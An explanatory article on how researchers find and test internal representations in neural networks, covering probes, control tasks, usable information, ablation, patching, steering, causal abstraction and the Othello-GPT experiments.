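# Internal representations in neural networks: what they are, how they are found, and what they reveal about behaviour

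## What is inside a network and what is being asked about it

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Researchers who examine those numbers often find that some vary with a recognisable property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural or which way a curve bends. They then say that the network has an *internal representation* of that property, which means at least that some state inside the network stands for it. Machine-learning researchers, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about what more the phrase should require.

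In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that developers and users of a large language model keep discovering new capabilities in it, some of them harmful, even years after its training. They hoped that working out the model's internal computation would explain such problems and perhaps let people anticipate them in models not yet built.

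### Neurons, layers and weights

The basic part of a network is the *neuron*, or unit, which holds a single number. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes how to compute that number. A unit takes the numbers y₁, y₂ and so on from the units that feed it, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection) and adds the products to get x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … It then passes the total through a fixed curve, in this paper 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Later networks mostly use other curves, but these must also be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than one linear layer.

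Units sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is the layer's *activation*. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input, so a claim about what a network represents at a given moment is a claim about its activations.

Training sets the weights. Back-propagation, the procedure Rumelhart and colleagues described, compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The desired output does not specify when the "hidden" units between input and output should be active, so the procedure has to determine this, which Rumelhart and colleagues said "amounts to deciding what these units should represent".

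### Family trees and word arithmetic

The simplest way to store things in a network is to give each one its own unit, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation. In a *distributed* representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network could learn useful patterns of this kind without a programmer choosing them. The network learned about two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian, each containing twelve people. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has-aunt", it had to name the right relatives. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked any two of them as alike. Those 24 units fed only six hidden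 units, which forced the network to represent each person with six numbers.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees and then inspected the weights. One of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The training facts stated none of this. No unit encoded a person's sex, and Hinton thought this was probably because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer. The network got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in another, though this is a very small test. It evidently succeeded because an English person and the Italian in the same position in the family tree had similar patterns, so what the network learned about one carried over to the other.

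Word vectors later made it look as though directions in such a space had meanings too. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) traces the idea to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that concepts are points in a space and relations are the differences between points. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a program that learns a vector for every word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" seemed to be a *direction*, a fixed vector that had the same effect wherever one added it.

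The demonstration was weaker than it looked. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that the usual method excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the method nearly always answered problems such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" with a word from the question: the counterpart of "scream" in 93% of cases and of "debugging" in 5%. Even with the rule, correct plurals were weak evidence of a consistent step from singular to plural, because ignoring the analogy and picking the nearest neighbour of the singular noun gave the right plural 70% of the time. That shortcut did poorly on other relations, such as adjective to superlative, where a consistent step is a more likely explanation for correct answers.

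Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derived the consistent steps between word vectors from the statistics of text. They treated each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or not) and assumed that each attribute independently multiplies the word's chance of appearing near any other word. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so vectors built from those logarithms shift by the same step whenever one attribute changes. In this idealised model, the analogies hold exactly. The researchers regard word arithmetic as the natural precursor of the directions now found in large language models.

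### From tokens to next-token scores

Most of today's language models are *transformers*, which also start from word vectors. A transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

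Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which consist of ordinary neurons and work on each position separately. In "The keys to the cabinet", the next word depends on "keys", and an attention layer can carry the fact that the subject is plural forward to the position of "cabinet". After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector with a learned vector for that token. A standard formula converts the scores to probabilities, making a token about 2.7 times as probable as one that scores one point lower. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

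The model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, gives a sense of scale. OpenAI lists 116.8 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, along with 36 layers and a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide for each token. NVIDIA lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so the model computes that many scores each time it produces a token. A prompt of a thousand tokens leaves more than 100 million numbers in the stream, counting the stream once after each layer.

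Because the stream is a sum, a vector that one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless something cancels it. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 17th number in the stream, to mean anything by itself. This is one reason researchers look for directions in the space.

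### Reading and changing an activation

Two dimensions are enough to show what it is to find a direction and use it. Suppose that an activation is h = (2, 1), and that a researcher has found a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) which stands for "plural". The direction has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. To find how far h extends along v, multiply the matching entries and add:

v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

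This sum is the *dot product*, and its value here is the reading for "plural". A *probe* is a small model that learns from examples how to take this kind of reading. *Steering* changes the activation. Adding 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4), gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading to 5.0. Subtracting 4v from the original activation lowers the reading to −2.0, which would stand for "singular".

Now let a direction at right angles to v, u = (0.8, −0.6), stand for "past tense". None of these changes affects it:

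| Activation | Coordinates | Reading for "plural" (v) | Reading for "past tense" (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, h | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After adding 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| After subtracting 4v | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Both coordinates of h changed each time, and neither of them alone was the "plural" number.

Real models contain something close to this. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. They found one component of an attention layer that adds a signal to the stream indicating whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron in the following MLP layer takes the dot product of that signal with its own weights, the same calculation the researcher performs in the toy example. The result is positive for plural subjects, which raises the scores of "are" and "were",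 and negative for singular ones, which raises the scores of "is" and "has". When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English sentences while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model predicted plural Spanish verbs.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single axis for grammatical number (singular or plural) in each of six language models, from the small GPT-2 to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the value along this axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Making the same kind of change at every step led a model to continue the American Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal".

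### Vehicles, contents and the three disputes

The researcher chose the label "plural", and the arithmetic would be the same if v had stood for "edible". Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, which is the state that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what that state is about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends these terms to people who study AI models. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the worked example, the vehicle is the extent of the activation along v, and the content is that the subject is plural. Writers on neural networks often blur the two by using "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the world, such as the fur in a photograph.

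Researchers can identify a vehicle exactly and still be unsure of its content. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) gives an example from neuroscience, in which a picture of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates the brain's primary visual cortex. On that evidence alone, the region could be detecting screens, scenes, complicated images or simple edges. The content of Schiffman's axis is also uncertain. Steering caused errors well beyond the four verb forms ("is", "are", "was", "were") that Schiffman had used to find the axis, which is good evidence that it concerns grammatical number in general. It is less clear whether it concerns the number of the noun already in the text or of the words still to come, since the two agree in ordinary sentences. In 1986, Hinton preferred to avoid such questions and suggested naming the set of people for whom a unit is active instead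 of saying what its activity means.

Most of the disagreement about internal representations comes down to three questions.

**What makes a state a representation?** According to Poldrack, neuroscientists are generally comfortable saying that a neuron represents whatever it systematically responds to. A stricter standard also requires that the system use the state, and a state can meet the first standard without meeting the second. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes experiments on a Llama model that had received conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases was nearly useless for steering. Adding it raised the paper's measure of compliance from 0.132 to only 0.156, while adding a direction that separated them less well raised it to 0.530. Philosophers also ask what gives a state one content rather than another, and what it would take for the state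 to be wrong.

**What form do representations take?** The "plural" example assumes that a concept is a direction. It might instead be a single neuron or, for something like the days of the week, a curved shape. Another question is whether activations divide into concepts in one correct way. Poldrack thinks there is no single correct way to reduce brain recordings to fewer dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues hoped that finding internal representations would tell us what a system will do. An internal reading for "plural" does predict the verb's form, but so does the subject of the sentence. A reading is worth finding only where it predicts something that the model's inputs and past behaviour do not already reveal.

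## The view that a network represents whatever can be read from its activations

On the most permissive view of representation, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A layer would then represent whether a sentence's subject is plural if someone could work this out from the layer's activations alone, whether or not the rest of the network uses that information.

Under this view, anyone can use a repeatable measurement to test whether a network represents something, and the result can be negative. The test requires no theory of how an internal state comes to be about something. In some cases, it also matters only whether the information is present. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech model whose activations reveal who is speaking, which is a privacy problem even if the model never uses the speaker's identity.

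The view also lets researchers compare systems that are built differently, such as a brain and an image classifier. In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, they show both systems the same pictures and measure how much each system's responses differ between every pair of pictures. They then check whether the two sets of differences match, which doesn't require pairing the neurons of one system with those of the other.

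### Four aspects and three levels

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many meanings of "representation" by four properties an internal state may have. One of its examples is a rat looking for food in a maze. A state in the rat's brain may carry *information*, meaning that it depends statistically on something in the world. The information may be *useful*, meaning that it bears on the rat's goals. The texture of the walls doesn't help the rat solve the maze, but it would help if the rat wanted to climb out. The information may be in a *usable format*, meaning that some later part of the system could read it. The state may also be in *actual use*, meaning that it affects what happens next.

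These aspects can come apart. The signals leaving the eye contain useful information about which objects are in view, but it takes a lot of further processing to identify the objects, so the format is not usable in the ordinary sense. From the four aspects, Baker and colleagues build three levels at which researchers think about representations:

| Level | A state represents something if | Typical test |
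|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | it depends statistically on that thing | look for a correlation |
| 2. Usability | it holds relevant information in a format that the system could read | train a simple probe |
| 3. Use | it affects later processing or behaviour | intervene on the state |

They think each level suits different research, so they do not consider the higher levels better. In 2024 they informally polled visitors to their conference poster, asking them to place themselves on the scale. Some visitors reported thinking about representations at a higher level than they published at, and none reported the opposite. This fits the fact that it is easier to show that a network contains information than to show that it uses it.

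The view that a network represents whatever can be read from its activations covers the first two levels, information and usable format. At the level of information, any non-constant function of the input counts as a representation. Every layer of a working network therefore represents the input, and by the same standard a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A claim about usable format is more demanding, and researchers usually test it with a probe.

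### How to train a probe

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probability a model gives a sentence is a poor guide to this, because people often write ungrammatical sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and many grammatical sentences are long and strange.

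A probe needs labelled examples, so Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from two collections of English text and labelled them grammatical. They then damaged a copy of each by inserting a few random tokens, deleting a few, or shuffling five neighbouring ones, and labelled the copies ungrammatical. Deletion, for example, turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" The labels were not perfect, since a language model classified only 93.72% of the damaged sentences in 5,000 of the pairs as ungrammatical.

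They ran every sentence through a language model and recorded the activation h at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. For each layer they trained a logistic regression, which converts the activation into a probability that the sentence is grammatical:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses the vector w and the number b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), plus a penalty α‖w‖² that discourages large weights. The dot product w·h is the same as in the "plural" example, so the probe's output depends only on the activation's component along the direction of w. When b = 0, a reading of w·h = 2.0 gives p = 0.88, and a reading of −2.0 gives p = 0.12.

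Wang and colleagues held out a fifth of the sentences to choose the best layer, generally a middle one, and the best value of α. They then tested the chosen probes on separate collections of sentences that people had assembled to test grammar. This is a much better test, because a probe could do well on the held-out sentences just by detecting random damage.

The probes separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the models' probabilities did, and they often worked in other languages though they were trained only on English. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the probe ranked a random grammatical Swedish sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the probabilities. But on pairs of Dutch sentences that differed only slightly, the probabilities did better in all four models tested.

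An even stricter approach is to train the probe on one rule of grammar and test it on another. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes trained on sentences with words like "any", which usually need a negative context, and tested on subject-verb agreement.

Researchers prefer linear probes because neurons also start by computing a dot product, so a single neuron could probably read any property that a linear probe can. Baker and colleagues point out that this assumption can be wrong in both directions. Real neurons can perform some nonlinear operations, so a linear probe may miss properties that they can read. Neurons in a brain also connect to relatively few others, so a probe may read directions that they have no access to. It is not obvious why linear probes work so well on deep nonlinear networks, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works*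 (2026) attributes their success to constraints in the networks' architecture.

### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined mathematically what it means for information to be in a usable format. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another to someone with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an encrypted message reveals as much about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computing power would break the code, even though the message is nearly useless to anyone who can't break it.

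Xu and colleagues therefore start by fixing a set V of predictors that the observer may use, such as all logistic regressions. A predictor f looks at x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible outcome y. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve:

Hᵥ(Y|X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y)

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty, where ∅ stands for seeing nothing:

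Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y|∅) − Hᵥ(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's measure. If V contains only logistic regressions, the average loss of a well-trained probe on new data, excluding the penalty on w, estimates Hᵥ(Y|X). Probing is thus a way to estimate usable information.

Suppose that an activation has two entries, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that Y is whether they match. The two entries together determine Y, so the activation contains one bit of Shannon information about it. But no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A logistic regression can do no better than give every case a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two entries, the result is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and a logistic regression can recover the whole bit.

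In Shannon's theory, processing X can never increase the information it contains about Y. Usable information can increase, as it did here, so it better describes what a deep network does. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information the network can extract about the objects in it, and the layers make that information easier to read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare networks. Unlike Shannon's measure, it is directional, so one network's activations may predict another's well even if the reverse is not true.

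The amount of usable information depends on V, the set of allowed probes. Allowing more powerful probes can raise the available predictive power but never lower it, which causes problems in practice.

### When the probe learns the task itself

If an activation preserves the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn to predict anything that depends on the input. Its success may then reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem was. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model that predates today's large transformers, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

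For comparison, they invented a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so that "dog" might have tag 12 in every sentence. Nothing about English connects words with these tags, and a probe can get them right only by memorising them one word at a time. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

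| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large probe also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Another reason for doubt is that it often mislabelled names like "Dataproducts" as plural, which the linear probe did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the large probe was detecting the signs of a name and of a plural separately and combining them itself.

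Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so probes on it may have relied more on recognising the word. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

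Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as a standard check. Researchers also adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning is copied into another run, and probes predict whether this patching will have the desired effect. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperformed it.

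*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the original control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity seemed to misjudge a new type of probe. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that an activation cannot contain the answers to a random task. An activation that identifies the word also determines its random tag, so the probe's accuracy on random tags is not due to the probe alone.

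Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how difficult it is for a probe to learn labels from activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first small batch of labels uncompressed. Both train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one, since labels to which the probe assigns high probability take few bits to send. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process with the next batch. If the activations have a clear structure that matches the labels, the probe learns it from the early batches and the whole message is short. Random labels take far more examples to learn, so the message is longer.

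ELMo's lowest layer gives each word the same vector in every context, and a large probe on that layer was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Message length corrected this ranking, at 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, but message length was never shorter for them.

### Untrained networks and correlated properties

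Another check is to try the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into one and could still read parts of speech from the result with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as from ELMo's trained second layer. Message length shows the difference more clearly than accuracy does. In a similar comparison, Voita and Titov found that replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7% but made the message about half again as long.

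*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The paper reports a similar result with the language model BERT. Even when the model's weights were entirely random, a probe could use its activations to predict, better than a trivial baseline, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

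On the information view, that result is true in a sense, because words like "awful" are strong evidence of a review's sentiment and a random network scrambles the words without erasing them. But the result doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment or learned to do so in training. Claims of that kind need a comparison with random networks, and the paper reports that for probes this comparison eliminates some apparent discoveries and makes others much smaller.

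Probes of trained networks can also mislead when the property of interest is correlated with another property. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may be recognising words instead. Shen and colleagues could predict the part of speech 62.8% of the time from word vectors that ignore context. Wang and colleagues similarly worried that their probes for grammaticality might be detecting plausibility, so they tested them on pairs of grammatical sentences of which only one was plausible. The probes were much worse than the models' probabilities at identifying the plausible sentence, as expected if the probes respond mainly to grammar.

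### Rebuilding activations from known properties

Shen and colleagues' *encoding probe* deals with several correlated properties at once by working in the opposite direction. An ordinary probe predicts a property from an activation, while theirs predicts the activation from a list of properties. For speech, the list covered acoustics (such as pitch), phonetics (which speech sound is present), the speaker, syntax and the words. They fitted a linear regression and measured how much of the variation in the activations it left unexplained:

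unexplained variance = (squared error of the reconstruction)/(total variation of the activations)

They then left out one group of properties, refitted the regression and checked how much the unexplained share rose. The rise measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

The results differed sharply from those of ordinary probes. In wav2vec2, a speech model, leaving out the speaker harmed the reconstruction less than leaving out either acoustics or phonetics. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. On their own, those accuracies might suggest that the speaker matters more to the activations than the speech sound does.

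Shen and colleagues also trained a version of the model to identify speakers. When they left the speaker out of their analysis, nearly all the variation in the top layers' activations went unexplained, while leaving out phonetics made almost no difference. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from those layers well above the baseline. A probe can evidently detect a property that accounts for a negligible part of the variation in activations.

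The results for syntax were more reassuring. In both BERT and the speech models, syntactic properties improved the reconstruction even when the regression already included the words, so earlier success in probing for syntax was not just a by-product of recognising words.

The encoding probe is less reliable for ranking different properties than it first appears, because a property described by more numbers tends to score higher. When Shen and colleagues cut their description of the words from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. Comparing the same property across models is safer. Like every probe so far, the encoding probe cannot show whether the model uses the information.

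### Error and definite content

Even with better measurements, the view does not explain how a representation can be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person reaches to the left for an object on the right, and their visual system seems clearly to misrepresent where the object is. But the states of that system still vary with the object's position as reliably as before, so they carry just as much information about it despite the error.

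Usability helps somewhat to explain how a representation can be wrong. A region of the human brain responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. Going by information alone, the region correctly represents "face or face-like outlet". If its task is to detect people, however, its response to an outlet is a mistake. An assumption about the reader can also allow for error, because a linear reader may confuse some outlets with faces even when the region's activity contains enough information to tell them apart. In either case, the researcher supplies the assumption, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this level provides no way to settle disagreements about which task is the right one.

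This view also doesn't settle what a state is about. In Poldrack's example, activity in the visual cortex carries information about screens, scenes and edges, so the view gives no reason to say that the cortex is detecting one rather than another. Correlation is also symmetric, so on this view causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes.

The two problems are hard to separate in language models. A grammaticality probe might give a high score to "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The model may have misrepresented the sentence as grammatical. Or the direction the probe reads may stand for something like "a sentence people would write", in which case the model's representation is correct and the probe's label is wrong. More probing of the same kind could show which properties the direction tracks most closely, but not which of them it is supposed to track.

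Some researchers therefore want a stricter definition. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) requires that part of a network become active when a concept applies, and that removing or changing that part also change the role the concept plays in the network's predictions.

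## The view that a network represents only what it uses

A probe can read the sentiment of a film review from a network with random weights, so finding information with a probe is weak evidence that the network represents it. On a stricter view, a state represents something only if later computation depends on the information it carries. The main argument for this view is that representations are supposed to explain behaviour. When people say that a model represents a noun as plural, they are usually explaining why it wrote "are". If the model would have written "are" without that state, the explanation is wrong.

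Information that can be read from a network's activations often matters little to its output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, by erasing a property such as part of speech from its activations and measuring how much worse its predictions became. To erase a property, researchers train a linear probe to detect it, remove the directions the probe reads, and repeat with new probes until no linear probe succeeds. The original probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions suffered, and erasing some easily read properties made little difference.

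### Ablation, patching and steering

Erasing a property is one of three common interventions. Take again the activation h = (2, 1), with v = (0.6, 0.8) standing for "plural" and u = (0.8, −0.6) for "past tense". *Ablation* removes the part of h that lies along v:

h − (v·h)v = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The reading for "plural" falls to zero, and the reading for "past tense" stays at 1.0. Researchers can also ablate a whole neuron or layer, and they often set it to its average value rather than zero, since zero may be unusual for it.

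*Patching* takes the new value from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activation from that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the component's activation with the stored one. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

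A patch can also replace only the part along one direction. Suppose that a second sentence, singular and in the present tense, has the activation (−2, −1). Its reading for "plural" is −2.0, which is 4.0 lower than that of h, so patching along v subtracts 4v from h:

| Activation | Coordinates | Reading for "plural" (v) | Reading for "past tense" (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, h | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
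| After ablating v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| After patching along v | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| After patching the whole activation | (−2, −1) | −2.0 | −1.0 |

*Steering*, such as adding 3v, is the easiest of the three to apply because it needs no second run, but the network may never produce the resulting value by itself.

A model may be using a component even if ablating it hardly changes the output. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers removed the component that usually did a job, and later components that were normally inactive took over, so the output hardly changed.

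### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property, with an experiment to test each. The activations must carry *information* about the property, and the model must *use* that information to perform its task. *Misrepresentation* must also be possible, meaning that an activation could represent the property incorrectly. Harding took the criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

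To test whether a model has information about a property, researchers check whether a probe can predict the property on new inputs. To test whether the model uses that information, they look for an ablation that makes such probes less certain about the property while barely affecting probes for other properties. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in the way one would expect from losing that property. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating grammatical number moves both to 50%, the model was probably using number to choose the verb. If the ablation instead leads the model to give "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output may also be worse, but number still determines the verb, so the edit must have disturbed something else.

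Researchers can test for misrepresentation by examining the model's mistakes. Suppose that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that this is because it represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. The explanation holds only if BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps criteria similar to the other two but drops misrepresentation as a requirement, which philosophers dispute more generally.

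No experiment can meet these standards in full. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The ideal edit would have to satisfy every plausible probe for every property. In practice, researchers can train several probes, check the properties most likely to cause confusion, and compare the edit with random edits of the same size. Harding therefore regards support for a claim about representation as a matter of degree.

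### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends the idea of use from a single property to a whole algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise.

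A natural algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second does, and the answer is "yes" when B₁ and B₂ agree. This algorithm is the *high-level causal model*. To claim that a network implements it, a researcher must supply a map from network states to values of B₁ and B₂.

In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers for the first two objects. Both units are zero when the objects match, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The map therefore sets B₁ to "match" whenever the two units are equal.

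Researchers test the map with a swap, also called an *interchange intervention*. For example, they take one input in which both pairs match and another in which neither does, so the correct answer to each is "yes". They then run the network on the first input, but replace the values of the units for B₁ with those from the second. In the algorithm, this changes B₁ to "differ" and leaves B₂ as "match", so the answer should be "no". Neither input would produce "no" alone, so the patch can't simply have carried over the second input's answer. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs, and the share of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

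Trained networks are seldom as tidy as hand-built ones. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network that had learned this task. They found no groups of neurons that matched the variables, but they found a match after rotating the activation space. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the rotation while the network's weights stay fixed. It rotates the activations from two runs, swaps the first few coordinates, rotates the result back and lets the run continue. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation so that the network is more likely to give the answer the algorithm predicts. Once the rotation is learned, the swapped coordinates span a *subspace*, a set of directions that the researcher takes to hold the variable. Similar swaps can test for reasoning steps that a language model never writes down.

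### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether a model uses a representation involves the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and the model had to predict the next square without being given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games could not explain this, because a copy trained without any games that start with one of the four possible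 opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, against about 25% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe may have worked out the board by itself. The comparison makes that less likely, because the untrained network's activations also contain the moves, in scrambled form, and the same kind of probe did much worse on them.

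Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by editing the model's representation of the board. They chose a square and used gradient descent to change the activation until the probe classified the square as holding a disc of the other colour. They made the change at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise draw on earlier information that still reflected the original board. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's predictions before the edit.

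In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average was even lower, at 0.06 errors. No game in the training data led to any of these positions, so the model's predictions could not have come from memorised patterns of which moves usually follow them.

#### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate.

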